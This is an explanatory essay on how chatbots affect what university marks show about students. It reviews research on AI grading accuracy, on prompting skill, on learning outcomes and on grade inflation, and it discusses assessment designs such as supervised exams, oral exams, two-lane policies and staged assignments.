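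Showing the graders some marked essays brought their marks much closer to the human marks but didn't improve their rankings. The average mark across the five models then differed from the human average by a mean of 3.2 points, while two people's marks differed by a mean of 6.8. But a grader can get close to the human marks without distinguishing better essays from worse ones, for example by giving every essay 65 when most deserve something in the 60s.

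The graders also relied too heavily on the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues corrupted some of the official solutions, for example by flipping a sign or moving a decimal point. The average error was about 8% of the available marks with the correct solution, 13% with no solution, and 32% with a corrupted one. On five multi-mark questions, all five graders gave zero to an answer that people had judged completely correct.

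When graders had no solution to check against, plausible wrong answers could get full marks. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer of 4,198,320 newtons included the force from the water but left out air pressure, which adds nearly six times as much force. Every grader gave it full marks, but the human mark was zero. On another question, the graders rejected 9.361 yards because the official answer was 9.4.

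GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers to the structured questions, so the correlations for those questions may be higher than they would be for students' work. Yeadon and colleagues treat these correlations as an upper limit, partly because students may use methods or make mistakes that an AI grader is less likely to recognize.

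## When students use a chatbot, whose ability does the mark record?

The mark on work a student did with a chatbot may reflect her knowledge of the subject, her skill at prompting, what the chatbot could have done without her, or only the fact that she used it. Prompting skill and subject knowledge are hard to tell apart because a person who knows the subject also knows what to ask.

### What beginners leave out of their prompts

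*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. The students saw the name and inputs of a Python function and a few examples of what it should return, and had to describe the function in English. An early OpenAI model then wrote the code from the description, without seeing the examples. If the code gave wrong results, the student could rewrite the prompt or give up.

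For a function that totals a grocery bill with sales tax, a student correctly explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add the results and apply the tax, but the code failed because the expected answers were rounded to two decimal places. The code passed once the student added a sentence about rounding.

Experienced instructors listed the information that each function required and checked which pieces the prompts contained. The code worked 86% of the time when a student's last prompt contained every piece, and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Some students made edits that led back to a wrong result they had already seen. Most of these students' edits only reworded their prompts, and they eventually solved 30% of their problems, compared with 72% for the others.

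Wording mattered much less. Lucchetti and colleagues replaced technical terms in the prompts with the looser ones that students use, and vice versa, then ran the prompts on two newer models. Correcting a student's vocabulary did not reliably make a failing prompt work. A misleading word could make the results somewhat worse, for example when the prompt used "print" for a result that the function was supposed to return.

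The method itself produces part of the gap between 86% and 40%, because the instructors based their lists on what successful prompts tended to contain. Still, the grocery example suggests that much of what looks like poor prompting is a failure to work out exactly what the program must do, a skill that programming courses also teach. Some of prompting may be a separate skill, since a student can understand a task perfectly and still misjudge how much of it the prompt needs to spell out.

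Ordinary homework demands less of this because the instructor has already written a description of the task, including how to round, and the student can paste it into the chatbot.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Weidmann (2025) that uses item response theory to estimate two separate abilities for each person instead of the usual one: $\theta$ for working alone and $\kappa$ for working with an AI.

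If AI gave everybody the same boost, a person's ability with AI, $\kappa$, would equal their ability alone, $\theta$, plus a constant, and one number per person would be enough to predict their answers. Riedl and Weidmann found that two numbers predicted people's answers better than one. The improvement was about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Two students who would both score 60 alone might score 70 and 90 with the same chatbot. The two abilities may still be related, just as height and weight are distinct but taller people tend to be heavier.

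People also improved on questions that neither they nor the AI could solve alone, so they were doing more than passing on the AI's answers. Those who did well with the AI tended to be better at theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows or believes. Theory of mind did not predict how well they did alone. This makes sense if using a chatbot well involves guessing what it has misunderstood. The evidence that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero gained nothing from AI is much weaker. The estimated effect was −0.07, but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so the true effect could be a substantial benefit or loss.

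### One midterm with AI and one without

*Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes an experiment at Georgia Tech that tested how much access to AI helps students in a real exam. In spring 2025, the instructor of a graduate course on time series randomly divided her class into two groups. One group could use AI on the first midterm and the other on the second. Complete data exist for 53 students in the first group and 59 in the second. Everyone could use notes and course materials, and software recorded their screens. The exam system disabled copying and pasting, so students had to type their questions to the AI.

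On the first midterm, the two groups' median marks did not differ significantly. On the second, the group with AI had a significantly higher median (p = 0.02). The researchers suggest that the second group had learned from the first group's experience, and conclude that AI helps students who are prepared to use it. But they did not measure the students' prompting skill, and students who used AI more often did not get better marks.

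The published figures also contradict the text, which says that the students with AI did better on the second midterm at both the lower and the upper quartile (the marks that separate the bottom and top quarters of a group). The table puts the lower quartile between 61.9 and 71.4 for the group with AI and between 64.0 and 75.0 for the group without, so if anything the students without AI did better there. The ranges for the upper quartile overlap almost completely, so the table would not support the claim even if its columns had been swapped by mistake.

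AI seems to have made at most a modest difference to students who already had their notes and had to retype the questions. It may help more on other exams. The paper cites research by Xiao and colleagues in which access to AI raised graduate students' scores on bioprocess engineering exams by an average of 36%.

### Who gains, and what remains afterwards

Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, taught 318 university students either Python or game theory, which the students had not studied before. Two thirds could use a GPT model while they studied and did an assignment. All the students then took a 20-minute exam without the model.

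The researchers read the chat logs to see how students had used the model. Those who mostly copied its answers did no better, or only slightly better, on the exam than students who had never had access. Those who tried a problem before asking, questioned the model's replies or corrected its mistakes did better. Students who started with more relevant knowledge were more likely to do these things.

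This difference in behaviour explains only part of why better-prepared students come out ahead, though the paper's title suggests it is the explanation. When Yi and colleagues took behaviour into account, the link between prior knowledge and exam score shrank by 19% in game theory and 32% in Python. No one assigned students to copy or to check, so those who checked may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway.

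Other trials also give conflicting results on whether practising with AI raises or lowers later marks without it. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students in which AI improved their performance but made it harder for them to learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarizes a trial at the University of Nottingham in which 572 students learned some Esperanto. Those who learned with ChatGPT did about as well on an unaided test as those who learned without it. The paper also describes a smaller trial in which medical students who had revised with ChatGPT scored 0.4 standard deviations higher on an orthopaedics exam. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* reports no difference in exam scores between two sections of an economics course, though the sections had only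 29 and 28 students.

So a teacher may not be able to tell from a high homework mark alone whether a student has learned more than usual or less. In a study of 26,811 Chinese school pupils that Fortune (2026) reports, homework scores rose by 18% among those who took up AI, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months.

### From 96 to 48.6 at Brown

In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, allowed take-home exams for the first time in his course on welfare economics and social choice. A gunman had killed two students at the university in December, and some students did not want to sit exams in a classroom. Enrolment rose to 86, about three times the usual number.

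The average on the midterm was 96, and nearly half of the class scored 100. Averages in earlier years had ranged from the 60s to the 80s, according to *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight back* (Svrluga, 2026). Serrano had made the exam harder than usual because students had unlimited time. When he and his teaching assistants gave it to ChatGPT, the model used an oddly convoluted method on one problem that had a direct proof. Many students had used the same method.

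Serrano told the class he suspected widespread cheating, and he moved the final into an exam room with a three-hour limit. TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* reports that 18 students then dropped the course and nine more did not come to the final. (Svrluga says all 27 dropped it.) The remaining 59 averaged 48.6, and three scored zero.

One possible objection is that the two averages describe different groups, because 22 of the 27 who left had perfect midterm scores. But their departure cannot explain the fall. If all 86 students took the midterm, and even if all 27 who left had scored 100, the other 59 must have averaged about

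$$\frac{86 \times 96 - 27 \times 100}{59} \approx 94.$$

The students who stayed therefore lost about 45 points. If the others left because they expected to fail, the full class would have done worse. Some may have left for other reasons, including the fear of classrooms that had led Serrano to offer take-home exams.

The two papers also asked different questions, and an honest student with unlimited time will usually do better than she would in three hours. Earlier classes are a better comparison, since none of them had take-home exams. TechSpot gives their usual range as 65 to 80. The midterm average was 16 points above the top of that range, and the final average was 16 points below the bottom.

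Copying from a chatbot would explain the first of these gaps, and the shared convoluted proof is good evidence that many students did copy. But copying alone does not explain why the class then did so much worse than earlier classes had under similar conditions. Students who had relied on a chatbot all term may have learned less. The promise of take-home exams may have attracted students who were weaker or less interested in the subject. The final may also have been unusually hard. The averages cannot show how much each contributed.

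The scores are also poor evidence against any one student. TechSpot concludes from a chart of them that probably only two people took both exams without AI. One scored 95.5 and then 95, and the other 55 and then 59. But a student who went from 90 to 70 might have been honest both times and needed more than three hours. Serrano discarded everyone's midterm marks, counted the final for 80% of the grade and lowered the pass mark from 50 to 40.

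Nearly half of the class scored 100 on the midterm, so it could also no longer distinguish a student who would get 95 in the exam room from one who would get zero.

### Half a million grades in Texas

A single class cannot show how common this is. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed 507,076 grades from 319 courses at a large research university in Texas, covering every autumn from 2018 to 2025. He had no records of which students used AI, so he measured how exposed each course was to it, using syllabuses published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. He used a language model to list every task that each syllabus required, such as "write essay" or "read paper". A course's exposure was the share of these tasks that involved writing or coding.

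Chirikov then compared how grades changed in courses with more and less exposure. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more after ChatGPT's release in courses with full exposure than in courses with none. The Decoder reported this as a 13-point jump in courses heavy on writing and programming, but few courses come close to full exposure. The average was 0.24, and for a course at that level the estimate implies an extra rise of about

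$$0.24 \times 13 \approx 3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Across all the courses, the average share of A grades went from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

More As could mean that students were learning more. To check this, Chirikov divided the courses into two groups by how much take-home work counted towards the grade. If AI had made students better writers, their grades should have risen in both groups, because students who have improved should also do better in supervised exams. In courses where take-home work counted for 30% or less, exposure had almost no effect on the share of As. Where it counted for more, the effect was 16 points larger, which is good evidence that AI was doing some of the work.

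The study provides little evidence about programming, since coding made up only about 1% of the tasks in an average course. As a check, Chirikov looked at oral presentations, where a chatbot should help less, and found no significant effect. But the estimate was 6 points with a standard error of 9, so the check can't rule out an effect as large as the one for writing.

Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found smaller effects at the University of Michigan. They classified courses by how much of the final grade came from unsupervised work in 2019. After ChatGPT's release, grades rose 0.01 to 0.07 points more on a four-point scale in courses with only unsupervised work than in courses with none. The range depends on whether the pandemic's effects on grading had worn off by then, and only the higher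 figure is statistically significant. Chirikov's figure for full exposure was 0.12. All these figures are well below the roughly 0.3 points between a B and a B+.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also tested more directly whose ability the grades recorded. Before the pandemic, a student whose SAT score was 100 points higher than a classmate's earned a grade about 0.21 points higher on average. If chatbots were replacing students' own ability, the link between SAT scores and grades should have weakened most in courses with a lot of unsupervised work. It weakened somewhat across the university, but not detectably more in those courses.

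That is somewhat reassuring about whole-course grades. But the archive of syllabuses left out computer science and business, where chatbots may have had more effect, and instructors may have marked more strictly or adjusted grades to fit the usual distribution. Most courses also combine several kinds of assessment. At McGill, replacing every student's homework marks with ChatGPT's barely changed how many students fell below 60, because exams made up most of the grade. So a course grade can remain fairly informative even when its homework component no longer is.

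### A marking scheme that rewarded the chatbot

A trial at Bocconi University in Milan controlled who used AI, which nobody had done in the Texas and Michigan data. The trial, reported in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), compared giving students a language model with training them to reason better. Several of the researchers were OpenAI employees or contractors.

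The 1,053 first-year students had to suggest how to make alumni more aware of the university's merchandise and more likely to use it. The researchers randomly assigned each class period to get ChatGPT with GPT-4o, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The training taught students to explain why an idea might work and when it might fail. Human graders marked the proposals from 1 to 5.

Students with neither kind of help averaged an estimated 2.09. According to the university's own account, Renda's *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, access to ChatGPT added about 0.86. Better writing and more ideas explained only part of the gain. The proposals also became more like those of three experts.

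The training had no such effect on the marks, but OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that the trained students explained their reasoning more clearly and produced ideas that differed more from their classmates'. The marking scheme covered only awareness and use of the merchandise, so it gave no credit for originality itself. On this assignment, a teacher could have told fairly well from the marks which classes had ChatGPT, but not which had learned to think about causes.

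That does not make the marks wrong. The trial does not show that the unusual ideas would have sold more sweatshirts, and a marketing manager may reasonably prefer a conventional proposal that works. The students with ChatGPT also had to decide what to ask and what to keep. But none of the four groups shows what ChatGPT would have scored on its own, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.86 came from those decisions.

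### When the model needs no help

The share that comes from the student depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose students give each question to a chatbot, check its answer and hand in the result. Let $m$ be the chance that the model is right and $d$ the chance that a student notices and repairs a wrong answer. If she never spoils a right one, her expected score is

$$m + (1 - m)\,d.$$

Take a student who knows the subject well and repairs 80% of the model's mistakes, and another who repairs only 10%:

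| Model's score alone | Strong student with the model | Weak student with the model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 64% | 28 points |
| 80% | 96% | 82% | 14 points |
| 98% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 1.4 points |

With the weakest of these models, the mark still depends a good deal on the student. With the best one, the gap between the two students is worth less than a single question on most exams. Yi and colleagues saw this beginning in their Python course, where GPT-4o made so few mistakes on the assignment that no student could stand out by correcting them.

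The same limit applies to prompting skill, which can add at most 40 points to the first model's score and 2 to the last model's. On much undergraduate coursework, the best models now score close to the last model in the table.

A student can also lower the chatbot's score. If she wrongly "corrects" 5% of the last model's right answers, she loses about 5 points, more than she could gain by fixing all its mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled the results of many experiments and found that when people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both by about half a standard deviation, but when the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI by a similar amount. Most of those experiments did not involve coursework, but a student who is weaker than her chatbot is in the second situation.

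The abilities that Riedl and Weidmann measured can still make a large difference on tasks that models do badly, and on projects where deciding what to ask is most of the work. But on a problem sheet that a model can complete without help, the mark records neither the student's skill at prompting nor her knowledge of the subject. A student who gets 82 working alone ranks below a classmate who got 98 by pasting the questions into a chatbot, and the marks do not show which of them could solve the problems in an exam room.

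## How can teachers design assessments whose marks still mean something?

Teachers do better to decide first what a mark should show about a student, and then choose assessment conditions under which it could show that. Making the problem sheet harder or forbidding chatbots will not necessarily make its marks informative again.

If a mechanics lecturer wants to certify that a student can solve unfamiliar problems on her own, the marked work has to be done where outside help isn't available. A three-hour exam can't show that she can plan an investigation and carry it out over six weeks. A test of whether she can build software the way engineers now do should allow AI tools, because it would be less valid without them. If the lecturer only wants students to practise every week, a record of who handed something in is enough. The weekly problem sheet used to serve all four purposes to some extent,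 so replacing it will take more than one kind of assessment.

### Let a model sit the assessment first

Any teacher can find out what mark a student could get without knowing the subject. The check takes about an afternoon:

1. Take the strongest model that students can easily get. Give it the assessment exactly as students receive it, with any notes or data files they have, and add no hints.
2. Keep its first answer to each question. Do the same in four more new conversations, because the marks will vary.
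3. Put the five sets of answers into the format students use, mix them with real scripts, and have somebody who does not know about the experiment mark them all with the usual scheme.
4. Write down the average mark, and the marks on each question.

The marker should not know which answers came from the model, because the check also tests how much credit the marking scheme gives for polished writing.

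MIT's committee on AI in teaching points out that many AI subscriptions record conversations for training unless the user switches this off. An instructor who tests next year's questions on an AI without changing that setting could put them into a future model's training data. Glessmer (2026) mentions a tool by Munoz that lets instructors test their quizzes against AI on their own computers.

The teacher can treat the model's mark as one a student could get without knowing the subject. If the model gets 55 and the pass mark is 40, a pass is no evidence of what a student knows, although an 85 still might be. The model's mark is a minimum for what students could get this way, since they can also retry, compare several models or correct a slip they notice. A high mark therefore shows that the assessment is vulnerable, but a low one doesn't rule that out.

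### How much can the last four points say?

Suppose a homework set has 25 questions worth four marks each, and the model averages 96. If its chance of a right answer is 96% on every question, the chance of a perfect set is $0.96^{25} \approx 0.36$. A student who pastes in the questions and reads nothing can expect:

| Mark | Chance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36% |
| 96 | 38% |
| 92 or less | 26% |

More than a third of the students who paste the model's answers will get full marks by luck, so a teacher can't conclude that a student who scored 100 found and fixed the model's mistake. Luck matters less if the model always fails the same question, but then all four points depend on that question, which the model may have failed only because it misread a diagram.

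Now suppose that half of a class of 100 paste, and that 8 of the other 50 score at least 96. About 37 of the pasters will also reach 96, so roughly four in five of the 45 students at the top of the class will have shown no knowledge of the material. A mark of 70 is good evidence that a student did the work herself, because a paster would almost never score so low. The marks are now more useful for finding students who worked alone and made mistakes than for finding students who understand the material.

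Stretching the scale so that 92 becomes a C and 100 an A would not help, because differences between scores in that range are mostly luck.

### Why the check goes out of date

If a lecturer at University College London had run this check on electromagnetism problems in late 2024, the result would have been badly out of date a year later. Advice goes out of date just as quickly. Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) passes on a suggestion from a 2024 book by José Bowen and C. Edward Watson, who thought that chatbots could routinely produce C-level work and that teachers should expect more of students. Chatbots now get As on much undergraduate coursework, so teachers need to repeat the check every term with whatever model students are using by then.

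The same is true of questions that teachers design to defeat AI. A teacher can put the data in a picture, refer to something said in last week's lecture, or add a misleading detail. But models can now read pictures, students can paste in the lecture notes, and newer models may ignore the detail. Even while these tricks work, they can make the test worse. Students may also lose marks because of an irrelevant passage, and a question chosen because models fail it may have little to do with the course. MIT's committee urged instructors to do more than "AI-proof" their classes, and to ask first whether each of their goals still makes sense, such as whether most students still need to write complex programs by hand.

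### Putting validity before cheating

Phillip Dawson, an Australian assessment researcher, and his colleagues argued in 2024 that universities worry too much about cheating and too little about validity. They think the most useful objection to cheating is that the mark no longer represents what the student can do, so the university may certify somebody who is not competent. The objection that cheating is unfair to other students is weaker if a university marks everyone against a fixed standard, because one student's undeserved A does not lower anybody else's grade. Another objection is that cheats don't learn, but part-time jobs and hobbies also take time from studying, and nobody punishes students for those.

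On this view, using AI becomes unacceptable when it threatens an assessment's validity. If a teacher finds that an essay does not show the student's own ability, giving it no credit is part of assessing the student, and any further punishment needs a separate reason. An assessment that relies on students avoiding AI, but can't stop them from using it, is a poor basis for important decisions.

Measures against cheating can also reduce validity. Software that monitors students through their webcams may exclude some who could have shown what they know. A program meant to detect AI writing may catch a few students and give the marker false confidence in everyone else's work.

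The argument is useful for comparing cheating with other problems, such as an exam hall that a disabled student can't use, but it is less helpful for judging individual students. When a model scores 96 on the homework, the teacher can't use the homework to be sure of any student's ability, even if that student did every question themselves. Withholding credit from every student would be consistent with the argument but very unfair, so it is better to change the assessment before students do the work.

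### Rules that students can ignore

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, distinguish discursive changes to an assessment, which are instructions that students can ignore, from structural changes, which alter the task itself. For example, a teacher could tell students to write their first draft without AI, which is a discursive change, or have them write it in class, which is a structural one. The model check shows the difference, because writing "no AI" at the top of the problem sheet leaves the model's mark at 96.

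Many universities use traffic-light labels to tell students how much AI they may use. Corbin and colleagues argue that these labels create an "enforcement illusion" because they look like real traffic lights but have nothing like the police and fines that enforce real ones.

The AI Assessment Scale, by Mike Perkins and colleagues, is a more detailed version of such labels. Its five levels are no AI, AI for planning, AI collaboration on the text, full use of AI, and experiments with new uses of AI. Brown University's committee thought the scale more precise than the older choice between no AI, some AI and unlimited AI, and noted that the Medical University of South Carolina has adapted it for the whole institution. The scale's developers ask students to document their use of AI instead of citing it, because nobody else can look up what a chatbot told them.

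Corbin and colleagues, as Carrigan (2026) summarizes in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, object that scales of this kind rely on students understanding the categories and complying with them, and on somebody being able to tell whether they did. A finished essay does not show whether a chatbot suggested its outline or wrote its paragraphs. According to Brown's committee, detection software can't distinguish a grammatical correction from wholesale drafting, flags innocent students, and is biased against non-native English speakers. The committee compared 13 universities and found none that endorsed it.

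Carrigan, who has run a large postgraduate programme, nevertheless thinks Corbin and colleagues are too dismissive of rules. Most students probably want to learn and stay out of trouble, and clear expectations help them do both. Rules also make it easier for students and teachers to talk about AI, and for a university to define misconduct.

Surveys partly support Carrigan. Greenwood (2026), in *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI*, cites Cornell research on more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities, of whom 9% said they had used AI to cheat. Brown's committee cites surveys in the United States and Britain in which a quarter of students had submitted assignments completed by AI. Students may under-report, and the surveys probably asked about different behaviour, but both figures suggest that most students don't hand in a chatbot's work as their own. But a teacher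 can't tell from a mark of 96 whether a chatbot did the work, so rules may improve students' behaviour without making their marks more informative.

They are also easy to introduce, and many courses have lacked them. Brown's committee used a language model to go through nearly 3,000 syllabuses and found that only a quarter mentioned AI in 2023–24 and a third in 2024–25. It recommended default rules based on what people already accept from human helpers. For example, a roommate may point out the confusing passages in an essay, but a professor elsewhere should not write its outline. The other recommendations were more AI tools, training for staff, revised academic codes, an alliance of universities to press technology companies, and a label for courses that teach AI literacy. None of the six requires a course to change how it assesses students, which is a little surprising given that a take-home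 midterm at Brown had just averaged 96. By the standard of Corbin and colleagues, the recommendations are therefore mostly discursive.

### Sydney's two lanes

In Australia, the University of Sydney (2024) announced a policy that avoids most unenforceable rules. Since the second semester of 2025, its assessments have been moving into two lanes. Lane 1 is for secure assessments, which students take in person under supervision, and examiners may allow, restrict or ban AI in them. Lane 2 is for open assessments, where students may use any relevant tool and examiners may not restrict AI. The university's slides list 13 types of secure assessment and 16 types of open assessment.

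Under the University of Sydney's two-lane policy, no teacher can set a take-home essay, ban AI and then treat the mark as proof of unaided writing. The policy also limits the amount of supervision, because secure assessments operate mainly at the level of the whole degree, according to the university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*. If several courses involve the same ability, the university can check it once instead of in each course. The University of Auckland has adopted the same approach and will apply it everywhere by 2027, according to *Two Lanes, One Question* by its students' association, AUSA.

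Corbin and colleagues support the idea but warn, in a passage Carrigan quotes, that relabelling an old essay assignment as "open" doesn't change what its mark means. Teachers have to redesign the work in the open lane too.

They also have to decide how much the open lane counts. Suppose open work is worth 60% of a course, the pass mark is 50, and a model scores 96 on all of it. A student who knows nothing already has

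$$0.6 \times 96 = 57.6$$

marks and passes with zero in the exam. If open work is worth only 30%, she needs

$$\frac{50 - 0.3 \times 96}{0.7} \approx 30$$

in the exam, which is still well below the standard that a pass is meant to certify. A separate pass mark for the secure part solves this problem. So does giving the open part no weight, or the same marks to everybody who completes it.

Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, no longer marks homework for correctness, because doing so rewards students who use AI and penalizes those who are honest. Greenwood reports that students still get credit for handing it in on time, although headlines said Borcherds had abandoned graded homework altogether. According to IT之家's *菲尔兹奖得主取消计分作业* (2026), a Chinese report on the case, Borcherds noticed that average marks in online exams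 had risen sharply, and he now relies mainly on in-person exams without electronic devices.

Borcherds himself calls completion marks "not a very good system". Students can still have a chatbot complete their homework, and they may do less work when nobody checks their answers. But marks that nearly everybody gets aren't meant to rank students, and a student who gets a hard question wrong no longer scores lower than a classmate who pasted it into a chatbot.

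### What supervised exams miss

A supervised written exam is the most direct way to find out what students can do without a chatbot. The Texas grades are indirect evidence that it works, because the rise in A grades linked to AI almost disappeared in courses that gave little weight to take-home work. One marker can also grade hundreds of scripts without knowing whose they are.

No method of securing an assessment is perfect. Dawson and his colleagues cite research from before ChatGPT that found cheating with another person's help was more common in exams than in assignments. MIT's committee called the current software for locking down students' computers buggy and intrusive, and preferred human supervision.

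The stronger objection is that exams cover so little. Say a student has learned six of a course's ten topics, and the exam has three questions on three topics chosen at random. She will on average be able to answer 60% of it. But her chance of knowing all three topics is

$$\frac{6}{10} \times \frac{5}{9} \times \frac{4}{8} = \frac{1}{6},$$

and her chance of knowing at most one is one in three. The same student could plausibly get 100 or 33. Ten short supervised quizzes, one on each topic, would remove this kind of luck, at the price of class time.

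Adding questions does not help an exam measure abilities that take longer than the exam to demonstrate. Brown's committee lists gathering evidence, building an argument, and editing and revising among the tasks that cannot be done in even a few hours. MIT's committee worries that if problem sets stop counting, students will stop doing the long, difficult work that teaches them most. It also fears that an MIT degree would then show only that its holder is good at exams.

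Anxiety also makes marks less accurate. Two students who know the same physics may get different marks because one panics when timed. Slow writers, people working in a second language, and students whose disabilities flare up unpredictably have similar problems. If the course teaches students to work quickly under pressure, as some medical training does, the mark should reflect these differences. Usually, though, they are construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in marks unrelated to what the exam is supposed to measure, and they affect the grade more when a single timed exam counts for more of it.

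Much of this criticism applies to short, high-stakes exams rather than to supervision itself. Some MIT instructors want rooms where students can work on long assignments or exams on paper, or on computers without AI. A student could write an essay there over three mornings, with her sources beside her and time to revise. That would test much more than a three-hour exam does, but it needs rooms, staff and a timetable that few universities have now.

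### Conversations that test understanding

MIT's committee recommends oral exams, portfolios, and take-home assignments followed by a conversation in class. A mark for written work no longer shows whether a student understands a correct solution, but an examiner can test this in conversation by changing a detail of the problem and asking what follows.

The evidence that oral exams measure understanding is mostly teachers' experience. Greenwood quotes Phil Gressman, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania who replaced a written final with individual oral exams in 2020 and has kept them. Gressman felt that follow-up questions gave him a better sense of what students understood. That is plausible, but he did not compare the marks with an independent measure of understanding.

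Giving 200 students a twenty-minute oral exam each takes 67 hours, not counting the time needed to agree on marks. A faster method is to choose a fifth of the class at random after each assignment for a ten-minute conversation, which takes less than seven hours per assignment. Over five assignments, a student's chance of at least one conversation is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. That may discourage copying, but it provides no evidence about the roughly one third of the class who are never chosen, so the conversations can't replace an exam.

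Oral exams are hard on students who stammer, are anxious about speaking or are working in a foreign language. Examiners also know whose answers they are hearing, and they can give help without meaning to, as Clever Hans's questioners did. For example, one examiner might wait silently after a wrong answer while another asks, "Are you sure?" Marks would be easier to compare if examiners used a fixed list of follow-up questions and recorded every hint they gave.

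AI can reduce the cost of oral exams. Panos Ipeirotis, who teaches at New York University's business school, had a voice agent examine 36 students at the end of 2025. It asked each student about their own project and then about a case from the course, and several language models marked the transcripts. The AI services cost a total of about $15. In a survey afterwards, 70% of the students agreed that the exam had tested their understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written one. The students' agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the marks were accurate. It would be more useful to test whether human examiners would have given the same marks.

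Where an oral exam is held matters more than who conducts it. The University of Sydney (2025) has shown its staff case studies of AI transcribing and assisting in online oral exams. A student at home can read out a chatbot's reply to the question she has just heard. Holding the exam in a supervised room prevents this, whether a person or a program asks the questions.

Researchers have begun to face the same test. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is requiring each paper submitted for 2027 to come with a video in which an author explains the work. Its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, so the video tests whether any of them can explain the proof, regardless of who wrote it.

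A video is weaker evidence than a conversation because an author can rehearse a script that a chatbot wrote, and nobody can interrupt to ask why the second lemma needs its assumption. The University of Sydney's *TL;DR* counts even videos with a student's own face and voice among the formats at risk from AI. The rule probably deters people with a reputation to lose more than it deters a first-year student whose video only one marker will watch.

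### Drafts and version histories

In staged assignments, students submit an outline, a draft and a revision, and receive comments in between. These assignments can show how a student's ideas develop, and they cover the long work that exams leave out. Brown's committee calls small classroom tasks of this kind a proven strategy. It argues mainly that they help students learn and make them less likely to turn to a chatbot the night before a deadline.

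Drafts are much weaker evidence of who did the work than they seem. A teacher can extend the model check by asking the model for an outline, a slightly clumsy draft, and a revision that responds to comments. If it can produce all three, requiring them adds work for honest students and very little for those who cheat. A version history can reveal an essay that appeared in four minutes, as MIT's committee notes. It is less useful against someone who slowly types out the chatbot's text. AI browsers may be able to complete assignments in course software without the student, according to Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World*, so records of online activity are not secure evidence either.

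A staged assignment becomes better evidence if at least one stage happens in person. Students could write the outline in class or spend ten minutes defending a change they made between drafts. Regular meetings are harder for students with jobs or children, and every stage adds marking. Carrigan doubts that universities can do this reliably for large classes. Teachers would end up collecting the stages through digital platforms, losing the security the stages were meant to provide.

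### Marking what students do with AI

Teachers can also let students use AI and grade the part the students are responsible for. This suits subjects in which professionals already use AI. MIT's committee reports that students in its advanced software engineering course can now build nearly production-quality programs in one term, whereas projects used to be small and somewhat unrealistic. The teacher can then grade students on their choice of design and their judgment of how well it works.

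In one popular assignment, students criticize a chatbot's answer, but a chatbot can write the criticism too. If the model gets 90 on "find the flaws in this AI-written essay", the assignment has the same problem as the one it replaced. The teacher can instead have students criticize a new flawed solution in a supervised room, such as one containing the mistake ChatGPT once made about the voting kiosk.

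If a mark is meant to show how skilfully students use AI, they all need similar tools. Otherwise, part of the mark reflects what they can afford. According to MIT's committee, many students there can spend $200 a month or more on AI, while many others can't. The university's service gives each person up to $30 of free credit a month. Brown's committee reports that about 15 to 20% of students avoid AI or refuse to use it, and recommends that courses which require it say so before students enrol.

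A course can also teach prompting as a skill. Paul Denny and colleagues designed exercises called Prompt Problems to do this and tried them in two introductory programming courses. Students see a picture of what a program should do, such as several inputs with their outputs. They work out the rule and describe it in words to a language model, which writes the code, and a computer then runs the code on test cases. Because the task is a picture, students can't just copy its text into the prompt, as they can with ordinary homework.

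A good mark on a Prompt Problem is evidence that a student, like the one who realized that her grocery bill had to be rounded, can infer a rule and state it completely. It does not show that the student could write the program. Changing the language model can also change the marks, since a stronger model may fill in a detail that the prompt left out. To compare this year's class with last year's, the teacher has to use the same version of the model for both.

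Showing the exercise as a picture is a weaker safeguard now that models can read images, because a student can upload the picture to a second chatbot and ask for the prompt. This hardly matters if the exercise is for practice. If the mark has to show that she can write prompts herself, she needs to write them in a supervised room, with access to the course's model and no other chatbot.
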